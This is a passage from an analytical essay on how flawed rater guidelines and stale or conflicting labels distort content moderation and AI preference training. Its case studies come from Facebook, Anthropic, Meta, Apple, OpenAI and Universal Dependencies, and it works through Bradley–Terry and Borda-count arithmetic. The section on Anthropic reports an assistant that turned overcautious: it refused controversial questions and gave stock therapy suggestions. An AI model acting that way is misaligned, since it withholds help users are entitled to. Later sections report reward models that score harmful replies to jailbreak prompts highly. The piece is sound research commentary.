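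Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, defended the rules as an attempt to set consistent standards for a worldwide community, but conceded that they "do not always lead to perfect outcomes". She also said that Facebook audited every reviewer's work weekly to check that reviewers followed the rules consistently, so a moderator who followed them by protecting white men but not black children would have passed.

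Eighteen months later, Max Fisher of the New York Times obtained a large collection of Facebook's moderation documents. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Reported ‘Rulebooks’ Show It’s Got a Serious Content Moderation Problem* (2018) summarises his findings. The guidance on hate speech alone ran to 200 pages, and its writers had tried to reduce complex issues to yes-or-no rules. Some of the rules were mistaken. According to NDTV, moderators in India were apparently told to remove comments critical of a religion as illegal. Indian law doesn't prohibit such comments, so moderators who followed the instruction perfectly would still have been wrong each time.

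Facebook (2018) rejected the charge that its rules were ad hoc. It described a forum held every two weeks, where human rights experts, academics and former law enforcement officers joined lawyers and engineers to discuss changes. It also told Gizmodo that the documents were training materials and not "a proxy for Facebook policy". That defence is weak because moderators follow their training materials.

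Bickert's other defence, made to the Times and quoted by Christian for Futurism, was that with billions of posts a day, even 99% accuracy leaves many mistakes. That is true, but it concerns how well moderators apply the rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since given much of the moderation work to AI systems. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from employees that these systems miss nuance and remove posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content. If a mistake means a departure from the rules, a system that always enforced the subset exception would get a perfect score.

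### Anthropic's evasive assistant

The best-documented case in preference training comes from two 2022 Anthropic papers about models that are now long out of date. Bai and colleagues collected their harmlessness data by having crowdworkers try to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour. At each turn the crowdworkers saw two responses and chose the *more harmful* one, and the other counted as the better response. *Constitutional AI*, published eight months later, describes the same instruction as asking for the more harmless response, although it mentions the reversed version in a footnote.

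Anthropic asked crowdworkers to compare responses by harm alone. A reply such as "I can't answer that" harms almost nobody, so it beats a response that helps with a robbery, but it may also beat one that carefully explains why the robbery is a bad idea. Anthropic preferred the explanation, but crowdworkers who picked the bare refusal as less harmful were following its instructions.

The models learned to be evasive, which *Constitutional AI* attributes to crowdworkers having rewarded evasiveness. Early on, many of them gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

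The instruction was only one cause of the problem. Crowdworkers continued each conversation from the more harmful response, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and the data contained few skilful replies to harmful requests after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator" model that could talk a user out of a bad plan, but the model couldn't learn this from their data. Refusing is also easier to learn than helping, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more prompts asking for ordinary help during reinforcement learning, without changing the instruction or the labels.

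For the second paper, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent response over the more evasive one if both were similarly harmless. This rule applied only to the tests that compared finished models. The human harmlessness labels used for training predated it, so the model trained on them was tested under a different rule. Its harmlessness rating fell during the later stages of training. The researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive, which the old rule rewarded and the new one penalised. Its lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the first paper. The new rule probably explains part of that change, but Anthropic had also hired its testers from a different company and trained the models from a different starting point.

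*Constitutional AI* describes the new rule in several ways. In one place crowdworkers should prefer the less evasive response when both are "equally harmless", and in another when both are "similarly harmless". The difference could change which response the reward model prefers. Suppose raters compare a bare refusal with an explanation 100 times. They find the explanation no more harmful in 40 cases, slightly more harmful in 50 and clearly more harmful in 10. If "equally" is read strictly, the explanation wins 40 times, and the best-fitting reward model scores it about 0.4 points below the refusal. If "similarly" lets raters ignore slight differences, the explanation wins 90 times and scores about 2.2 points above the refusal.

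Anthropic's new model learned harmlessness from an AI grader that applied one of 16 principles to each comparison. The resulting model was "virtually never evasive", but with too much training it could be overly harsh or add stock reassurances. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and overblown responses and thought this helped, but gave no figures.

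In their later work on rule-based rewards at OpenAI, Mu and colleagues counted both unsafe answers and refusals of safe requests as failures. A company that tests only for harmful answers can't detect unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses everything would pass.

### When the examples teach something else

A guideline can have sound rules and still mislead raters through its examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can answer questions. Crowdworkers had written the test items after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and then searched for it in the crowdworkers' items.

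| Benchmark | Pattern | Share of instruction examples | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration of events) | "How long" | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning) | "How many" yards, points, field goals, etc. | 70% | 62.5% |
| CLARIQ (clarifying questions) | "Are you", "Would you" or "Do you" | 72.2% | 89% |
| QUOREF (who or what a phrase refers to) | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 60% |
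| HYBRIDQA (questions on tables and text) | "Which" followed by a verb such as "is" | 29.4% | 15.1% |

Across all the benchmarks, the main pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the collected items. Some of this overlap could be natural, since a question about duration may well begin with "How long". But when Parmar and colleagues compared MC-TACO and QUOREF items that people wrote with and without seeing examples, the pattern was much less common in the items written without examples.

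The researchers then trained models on seven of the benchmarks, using only the items that followed the pattern. They scored answers by F1, which here measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it, while a larger model averaged 54.5 and 50.0. These averages exaggerate the benefit of size, because only the smaller models' average includes DROP, where the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Without DROP, the smaller models lost about 16% of their score and the larger one about 8%.

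Most of the gap disappeared when the models trained on all the data, with and without the pattern. The smaller models then scored 56.4 and 52.4, and the larger one 54.8 and 53.4. On DROP, the items without the pattern even became slightly easier. The damage therefore came largely from how little the training data varied. Some of the remaining gap may exist because items without the pattern are harder. The largest of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

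Raters in preference training mostly choose between responses, a kind of task that Parmar and colleagues did not study. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the user's side of each conversation, so narrow examples could have limited the kinds of request in the data. Examples of good and bad responses could also mislead raters, for instance if the accurate answer is always a bulleted list. The risk is at least as great for an AI grader, because its prompt often includes examples, as in *Constitutional AI*.

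More examples don't necessarily help. In five of the benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the instructions, and these five had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest collecting a varied pool of examples and showing each annotator a different random sample. They also recommend checking new data for the examples' patterns during collection.

### Meta's standards for chatbots

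Meta has also disowned examples that it once included in a guideline. Reuters made the case public in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), which also ran as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Reuters had reviewed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

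Meta's standards permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, although they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

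Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters raised. The standards prohibited hate speech but allowed a chatbot, on request, to write statements demeaning people for protected characteristics. One example was an argument that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta did not comment on this example. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, was puzzled that the company would allow this and pointed out that producing such material is different from letting a user post it. A company that adapts its moderation rules for a chatbot may therefore carry over permissions that made sense only for what users post.

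It isn't publicly known whether these passages affected any model. The document was meant partly for training, but Reuters did not report any labels made under it or any model trained on such labels. Earlier news reports had described Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers, but the chatbots could have learned that from other data, with the standards merely failing to discourage it. Contractors were reportedly using a revised version in training later in 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, and that version bars romantic roleplay if the user is a minor.

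The standards also set only a minimum, stating that acceptable responses weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". If a flirtatious response and one that changes the subject are both acceptable, raters need another rule to choose between them. A rule that favours engaging conversation could then lead them to prefer the flirtatious response, which the standards only permitted.

### Error or contested value?

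Meta disowned its passages on children, while Facebook defended the rule that left black children unprotected. Many people would call both rules wrong, but an auditor who reports a value error is making a narrower claim. It depends on the following argument:

1. A rule is an error if the people entitled to set the model's behaviour would reject its results on reflection.
2. Reflection means that they have the facts right, have seen the cases the rule decides, including the awkward ones, and have compared the rule with their other commitments.
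3. If they would still keep the rule, a critic who objects to its results disagrees with them about values.
4. A critic's disapproval is therefore not enough to show that the rule is an error.

The Indian rule was factually wrong. Anthropic's researchers saw that ranking by harm alone was wrong once they saw what it rewarded, and Meta said the passages on children contradicted its other policies. The subset rule is harder to classify because Bickert knew what it did and still defended the rules as a whole, but she didn't say that Facebook would have chosen that answer about black children if it had started from their case.

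By the first premise's definition, a company that calmly endorsed a cruel rule would have made no error. This may seem to give companies too much authority, but the rule could still be immoral or illegal, and critics should say so. Calling it an error would suggest that the company hadn't meant it. People can also dispute who is entitled to decide, and if a company has promised to follow a representative panel, the panel's judgement counts.

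In practice, nobody can observe what a company would think on reflection. Meta removed its passages after reporters asked about them, but bad publicity can make a company drop a rule it still privately likes. Approval is no better evidence, since Meta's chief ethicist had approved the same document.

In late 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted a call for a complete halt to Muslims entering the United States. Facebook's written rules prohibited calls to exclude a protected religious group, and the internal documents suggest the post broke them. According to people familiar with the decision, Mark Zuckerberg kept it up because it was part of the political discourse. Facebook's *New York Times Update* (2018) gives the official position that the comments did not break its standards, because Trump was running for office.

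A moderator who deleted the post would have been following the written rule. Facebook rejected that result, so by its own standards the rule was missing an exception, and retraining the moderator would have been the wrong remedy. An auditor could find the missing exception by comparing the written rule with Facebook's decision. (One person close to the decisions offered another reading, in which "Muslim immigrants" were only a subset and the rule had never covered them.)

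People who know all the facts of the case can still disagree about whether candidates should have an exception. Voters have a strong interest in knowing what candidates propose. But a call to exclude a religious group may do more harm when it comes from someone who could carry it out, and ordinary users would lose their accounts for saying the same thing. A company might even reverse its choice when the political climate changes, without having found any mistake in it.

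Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a speech in favour of the same ban, and the guideline requires raters to prefer a refusal. An auditor could replace Muslims with Christians and check whether the same preference applies. If it doesn't, and the company can't explain the difference, the rule is probably an error. But this conclusion assumes that the company wants to treat all religious groups alike. The law professor Danielle Citron criticised Facebook's rules for this even-handedness, which in her view protected those who least needed it at the expense of those who did. A company that agreed with her might accept different answers for the two religions, while one that agreed with Facebook would see a fault. The auditor therefore has to ask the company which result it intended.

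## Revised instructions and mixed versions

A company can quickly correct a wrong rule in its guideline, but the labels that raters made under the old rule stay in the dataset. If the rule for questions about drug doses changes in April from favouring refusals to favouring answers, the March labels will contradict the April ones. The same question about the maximum dose of ibuprofen may appear twice in the data, with the refusal preferred once and the answer preferred once, even though both raters followed their instructions.

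If the company pools the two batches, it also trains on a mixture. The reward model receives no version number, so the version is hidden context, and the model can at best fit an average of the two rules. The company may also test its model under a different version from the one used to label the training data. The same model, refusing dose questions, would then pass in March and fail in April.

### When 7% of the labels are out of date

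Suppose raters label 70,000 comparisons under version 1 of a guideline and 30,000 under version 2. The two versions lead to different winners in 10% of comparisons, all about drug doses. For simplicity, assume that these comparisons are equally common in both batches and that raters make no mistakes.

| | Labelled under version 1 | Labelled under version 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions agree | 63,000 | 27,000 | 90,000 |
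| Versions disagree | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| All comparisons | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |

Only the 7,000 old labels on dose questions, 7% of the dataset, are out of date. But they make up 70% of the labels on those questions, so the majority label there is still the one that version 1 requires. The reward model fits these labels best when it scores the refusal $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85 points, above the answer, even though the company has changed its rule.

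More generally, if a share $s$ of the labels is old and the versions disagree on a share $d$ of comparisons, then

$$\text{share of labels out of date} = s\,d, \qquad \text{new rule's lead on disputed items} = \ln\frac{1-s}{s}$$

The second formula doesn't contain $d$. A revision that affects one comparison in a thousand leaves almost no outdated labels in the dataset, but training still favors the old rule on the disputed items if more than half the labels were collected before the revision.

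If the same 7,000 wrong labels were scattered at random over all 100,000 comparisons, the right response would win 93% of the time on every topic and lead by about 2.6 points.

Adding new data fixes the problem slowly. The company would need 40,000 more ordinary comparisons under version 2 to bring the two rules level on dose questions. For the new rule to win 95% of dose questions, the company would need 1.33 million version 2 comparisons in total. Collecting extra comparisons only about drug doses would be far cheaper, since 4,000 would bring the rules level.

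A test set drawn from the same mixture would not reveal the problem. A reward model that always applied version 1 would match 97% of the test labels and one that always applied version 2 would match 93%, so a company choosing between them by test accuracy would pick the one that applies the outdated instructions.

### Facebook's lost exception

A guideline can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Öcalan's isolation*, a 2021 ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's and Instagram's moderation decisions, concerns an exception that Facebook had lost. Facebook wrote it in 2017, partly because of international concern about the imprisonment of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). The exception let users discuss the prison conditions of people whom Facebook had designated as dangerous. In 2018 the company switched to a new review system and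 failed to transfer the text. A training annex still contained it, but Facebook admitted that moderators would have struggled to find it there.

In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and called for a conversation about his solitary confinement. A moderator removed the post as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK, and a second moderator agreed. Facebook found the missing guidance and restored the post only after the user appealed to the Board and the company had to explain its decision.

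Facebook told the Oversight Board that it was "not technically feasible" to work out how many posts it had removed while moderators lacked the guidance. It didn't collect error rates for individual rules within the policy, or for exceptions that existed only in internal documents. The Board recommended that Facebook restore the guidance and check the automated systems that enforced the policy. Where necessary, it wanted Facebook to exclude the resulting errors from the systems' training data and add new data that reflected the exception. That would have required finding the wrong removals, which Facebook had said it couldn't count. The Board did not establish whether any automated system had learned from them.

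There were other faults besides the lost text. The Board thought that the post shouldn't have counted as "support" even without the exception, and Facebook didn't publicly define the word until June 2021. Still, the case shows why a version number may not be enough. Facebook had never withdrawn the exception, so an auditor who read only the official rules would have concluded that the moderators had made a mistake. A company needs to keep a copy of the instructions its raters could see on the day they applied each label.

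### Apple's changing instructions

Planned revisions can be very frequent. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes around DEI, vaccines* summarises a 2025 Politico investigation of data annotation for Apple's AI models. About 200 people did this work at the Barcelona office of Transperfect, a subcontractor. Politico compared the instructions they had used since 2024 with a version that Apple issued in March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office (MobileSyrup, 2025).

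The new version reportedly dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added vaccines, elections, several disputed territories, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave annotators more detail on how to handle questions about Trump, but didn't change how the model should behave towards him.

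Apple said that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false", and that it regularly updates the topics it uses to evaluate its models. Transperfect also denied the report, saying that it had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the previous year and that none of them changed any policy. AppleInsider points out that neither company denied that the guidelines are updated regularly.

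The figure of 70 updates is useful to an auditor whether or not the motive was political. It averages more than one update a week, so a single week's labels could follow two versions. Transperfect may have been counting changes to several documents, though, and many of them may have been trivial. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) lists three versions of Apple's "Preference Ranking Guidelines", issued between September 2024 and January 2025. The document is about 170 pages long and may or may not be the one Politico saw. The changes between versions were apparently not huge, but small changes can matter, as the difference between "equally" and "similarly" harmless did in Anthropic's rule on evasive answers.

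Apple also said that it trains its own models and uses outside vendors to evaluate them. If so, the March revision may have changed Apple's tests rather than its training labels. A model's score on questions about vaccines could then have changed between February and April even if Apple had not changed the model. Apple could have checked for this by having annotators judge the same responses under both versions of the guidelines.

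### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

OpenAI deliberately had InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first in training but not in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but worried that putting these first in training could teach the model to refuse innocent requests. They also thought the right amount of refusal depended on the application, and wanted developers to be able to adjust it when using the model.

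The project's routine checks could not have revealed the mismatch. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by labelers left out of their training. The small gap is good evidence that the models had not merely learned the habits of a few people. But both groups were labeling training data and putting helpfulness first, so neither figure shows how well the models would have predicted choices made under the evaluation rules.

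In the final evaluations, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so the mismatch evidently didn't ruin the model. When one response is better by every criterion, both orders of priority favour it, and this is probably common when one model is much weaker. For the same reason, the 85% figure is weak evidence about requests where being helpful conflicts with being harmless. OpenAI would have had to score those requests separately to measure how much worse the training order had made the model's responses.

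### How Universal Dependencies changed its rules

Universal Dependencies (UD) is a shared scheme for marking grammar in many languages. Annotators link each word to the word it depends on and label the link. Hajič's *Universal Dependencies* (2017) dates the first version of the guidelines to October 2014 and the second to December 2016. The first release under the new guidelines followed in March 2017, with 70 treebanks.

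Universal Dependencies published a draft of version 2 for discussion and told treebank developers not to implement it yet. It released the final version with reports explaining each change and why other things were left as they were. These reports help an auditor tell a deliberate choice from an oversight. The project's *Executive summary of changes from v1 to v2* also gave developers a checklist. Some entries describe faults in the old text. For example, the project removed the label "name" because annotators had wrongly applied it to all names.

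Some changes required more work than others. The label for direct objects changed from "dobj" to "obj", which a program can replace everywhere. The label "nmod" had covered "on the train" both in "the man on the train" and in "She slept on the train". Version 2 keeps "nmod" for the first and introduces "obl" for the second. A program can usually make this change too, because the old annotation records whether the phrase depends on "man" or "slept". "She is a doctor in Leeds" is harder because "doctor" is both a noun and the main predicate, so either label could apply to "in Leeds".

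TurkuNLP's *Specification of v1-to-v2 conversion and validation* therefore has a program convert the clear cases of "nmod" and flag the rest for manual inspection. In *udapi.block.ud.convert1to2 module*, the documentation for one conversion script, Popel warns that the script makes only some of the changes and that users should check the output. The script marks doubtful cases "ToDo" and counts them. Popel also warns against running it twice on the same data, which is easy to do by mistake when a file doesn't record its version.

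Universal Dependencies (UD) records the guideline version in its release numbers. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) explains that the first digit is the version of the guidelines, so release 2.5 follows version 2. Scripts also check each change to a treebank, and according to UD's *Validation*, the project can't release a treebank that fails. But according to TurkuNLP's specification, people sometimes get round these checks by adding a forbidden label to the list of permitted ones. UD introduced the first automatic test of whether annotations obey the universal guidelines only after release 2.1, so the earliest version 2 treebanks came out without one.

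Preference data is harder to convert. A leftover "dobj" is easy to find because UD version 2 has no such label, but "response A won" is a valid label under every version of a preference guideline. The old UD annotation also contained the facts needed to apply the new rule, whereas a stored comparison usually doesn't include the rater's reason. A program could find old comparisons about drug doses in which a refusal beat an answer, but it shouldn't simply reverse them, because some of those answers may have given a dangerous dose and should still lose under the revised guideline.

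### Relabelling, tagging and dropping old data

For the 100,000 comparisons in the example, the main remedies would work out as follows.

| Remedy | New labels needed | Comparisons left for training | Labels on dose questions that follow version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100,000 | 30% |
| Relabel all old comparisons | 70,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| Relabel only the affected ones | 7,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
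| Drop only the affected ones | 0 | 93,000 | 100% |
| Drop all old comparisons | 0 | 30,000 | 100% |
| Tag each label with its version | 0 | 100,000 | 30%, but the model can tell them apart if it receives the tag |

Relabelling or dropping only the affected comparisons looks best, but the company first has to find them. An AI grader could judge every old comparison under both versions of the guideline, and human raters could relabel those where the two verdicts differ. If this method caught 90% of the affected comparisons and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, raters would relabel 9,450 comparisons, less than a seventh of the old data. That would leave 700 outdated labels, and 93% of the labels on comparisons about drug doses would follow the new rule.

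Finding the comparisons affected by a revision is harder when the revision isn't tied to a topic. If OpenAI had wanted to apply its evaluation priorities to InstructGPT's training data, the affected comparisons could have been about anything. But OpenAI had labellers mark whether each output contained made-up facts or harmful advice. A company that stores these labels with its training data can look for comparisons in which the preferred output has one of these faults and the other doesn't. If the company revises its guidelines to favour a warmer tone throughout, however, the result of almost any close comparison could change, and the company may have to relabel everything or start again.

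A company can estimate how many labels a revision would change by relabelling a random sample, provided it allows for raters' inconsistency. Suppose 25% of labels change when raters repeat their work under version 1. If version 2 reverses the rule for 10% of comparisons, then $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 30\%$ of labels will change when raters relabel under version 2. A company that relabelled only under version 2 might attribute all 30% to the revision, which accounts for only 5 points. Relabelling a second sample under version 1 would show how much change to expect without the revision. With 500 comparisons in each sample, a 5-point gap could still be due to chance, so the company would need a few thousand.

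Dropping all the old data is simple, but in the example it discards 63,000 good labels to get rid of 7,000 bad ones. This loss may matter less if the old comparisons are between responses from a much weaker model. Dropping only the affected comparisons keeps the good labels, but leaves just 3,000 on drug doses, the subject the company has just changed its mind about. The Oversight Board advised adding new training data as well as excluding the errors, which addresses this weakness.

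Adding a version tag takes almost no effort if the company does it when the rater makes the label. The tag has no effect by itself, but it makes the other remedies much easier. A developer could give the tag to the reward model as an extra input and set it to version 2 during reinforcement learning. In principle, the model could then learn from all 90,000 undisputed comparisons while keeping the two rules on drug doses apart. It would still have only 3,000 examples of the new rule, and it might confuse the effect of the version with other differences between the batches, such as new raters or a new model. Tags based on the date of a revision will also be wrong for labels from raters who kept using the old text for a few days.

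OpenAI's rule-based rewards avoid much of the relabelling. Mu and colleagues designed them for a chatbot that a company periodically retrains to follow an updated policy, and they note that repairing human labels is often expensive and slow. The AI grader grades responses during reinforcement learning, so there is no large store of safety labels to go out of date. If the company decides that an apology no longer improves a refusal, it can change the ranking and fit the weights again. But a new definition of "judgmental" would make some of the hand-made labels used to tune the grader's prompts wrong, and changing the safety rules doesn't update the older judgements in the reward model for helpfulness.

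## How a fault in the labels reaches the model's behaviour

Labels made under a bad rule affect users only if the reward model learns the rule from them and the policy then learns it from the reward model. Each step can weaken or strengthen the error, depending largely on how the wrong labels are distributed.

### Random mistakes

Suppose raters prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 90% of the time, but press the wrong button in 20% of comparisons, whichever answer they prefer. They then choose the accurate answer intentionally in $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of comparisons and by mistake in another $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$, so it wins 74% of comparisons in the data instead of 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap shrinks from $\ln(90/10) \approx 2.20$ to $\ln(74/26) \approx 1.05$, but the accurate answer still has the higher score.

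In general, if raters flip a share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random, a true preference $p$ appears as

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. If raters tossed a coin in 40% of comparisons, the flip rate would be 20%, and enough data would still reveal the right order.

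In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped up to half of the training labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, trained two small reward models on the result, and tested them on unaltered labels. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. This roughly matches the formula, under which the gap halves at about 19% for a 90% preference and 25% for a very weak one. Accuracy fell much more slowly, because it depends only on which response scores higher. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, a drop few companies would notice.

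A language model then wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used each damaged reward model to pick the response it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N. Wu evaluated the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. When half the labels had been flipped, the picks were no better than random choices. Yet the scores that every damaged model gave its own picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a rising reward during training is not evidence that the labels were sound.

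It also matters which comparisons raters get wrong. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the widest margin between the responses or those with the narrowest. Flipping the clear cases left most of the signal intact and, in the smaller model, reversed 23% of preferences on the test pairs. Flipping the close cases nearly destroyed the signal and reversed 40% of preferences in that model. A fault in one of a guideline's finer rules, which probably matter most in close cases, could therefore do more damage than its share of the labels suggests.

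### Would raters notice a wrong label?

Wu also tested for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. For four of the 20 pairs, that page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. The crowdworkers raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swapped cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

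Some participants defended the response they had rejected. One had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its specific and accurate information.

Wu concludes that raters partly construct their preferences while answering, and that this corrupts the training signal. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the swap came after the choice, when a normal project would already have stored the right label. Participants also saw only one of the two unfamiliar texts on the second page, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. The result does suggest raters would rarely catch a software error that recorded the wrong winner. It also means an auditor can't simply trust the reasons raters give afterwards. A company that asks raters which rule decided a comparison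 should ask before they choose, then check whether their choices fit that rule.

### Two readings of one rule

When raters read an ambiguous rule in two ways, each label can be correct under one of the readings. For example, raters might follow a rule to prefer "direct" advice when they compare responses to a tenant whose landlord wants them out by Friday. Response A tells the tenant to call a lawyer today. Response B briefly explains what the tenant can do without a lawyer. Response C gives the same advice as B at twice the length.

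Suppose 60% of raters take "direct" to mean short and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% take it to mean giving advice without sending the user to a lawyer, and rank the responses B, C, A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The average in the last column is the Borda count, named after a voting rule that ranks candidates in this way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on labels with hidden context ranks responses by this count:

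$$\hat r(a) > \hat r(b) \iff BC(a) > BC(b), \qquad BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of all raters, across both readings, who prefer $a$ to $b$. (The original definition also counts a tie of each response with itself, which doesn't affect the order.)

B therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the table puts B about 0.3 points above A. Without C in the data, A would lead B by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.4 points. So the chatbot's advice to tenants would depend on whether the developer had happened to sample a long-winded third response, which has nothing to do with what the company meant by "direct".

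B may still be a reasonable compromise, since every rater ranks it first or second. Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about cases in which the two groups have unequal stakes. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the customers who rate it come from well-off families. These customers prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns the same preference, even though the information is a small nuisance to most students and very valuable to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only the winners of comparisons can always recover the average benefit of each response. A company with divided raters therefore needs to find out how they read the rule or who they are, because better statistics alone can't solve the problem.

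Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group in the example falsely ranked C above B, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Many datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so a real reward model has to generalise from similar prompts and may not follow the Borda order exactly.

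If the readings are evenly divided, they cancel out, and an irrelevant feature may decide the score. Suppose half the raters want a lawyer mentioned and half don't, but 60% of both groups like bulleted lists. A response with a list then scores 0.4 points higher than one without, while mentioning a lawyer makes no difference. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report something similar from building a dataset of 40 million comparisons. In their early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. Writing down the intended preference for each pair, to avoid conflicts, helped to prevent this. They gave no figures and described the finding as under-studied. Wu's random flips had a comparable effect, raising the correlation between a response's length and its reward from 0.16 with the original labels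 to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped.

### Detecting a hidden division

Anthropic deliberately had raters judge half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. If a developer combines the two halves without marking them, the reward model has to fit both standards at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the combined data. They then tested each model by having it score a safe response and a harmful one to each of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

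| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | $r^2$, first version | $r^2$, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The combined model preferred the harmful response on a quarter of the prompts. It was much safer than the model trained for helpfulness alone, but far less safe than the harmlessness raters would have wanted.

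The last two columns come from a method for detecting the division, called distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, the model estimates a range of scores for each response. In the first version, the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

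where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores. From either one, the researchers calculated

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and response explain. The method attributes the rest to hidden context. In both versions, $r^2$ was lowest for the combined data.

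An auditor couldn't diagnose a dataset from $r^2$ alone, since it was 0.53 with mixed objectives in the first version and with a single objective in the second. The auditor would also need comparable data labelled to a known, uniform standard. Careless raters also lower $r^2$, because their inconsistency counts as hidden context. The ranges for individual responses are probably more useful, since an auditor can read the responses with the widest ranges and look for a rule that raters might interpret in two ways.

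Using the ranges can also make the reward model more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues compared responses by the bottom of the range (the first percentile), the second version ranked the harmful response higher for only 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary combined model's.

### A systematic lean

A clear but wrong rule makes raters lean in one direction, and reinforcement learning can multiply that lean. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which has weight $\beta$, the final policy is

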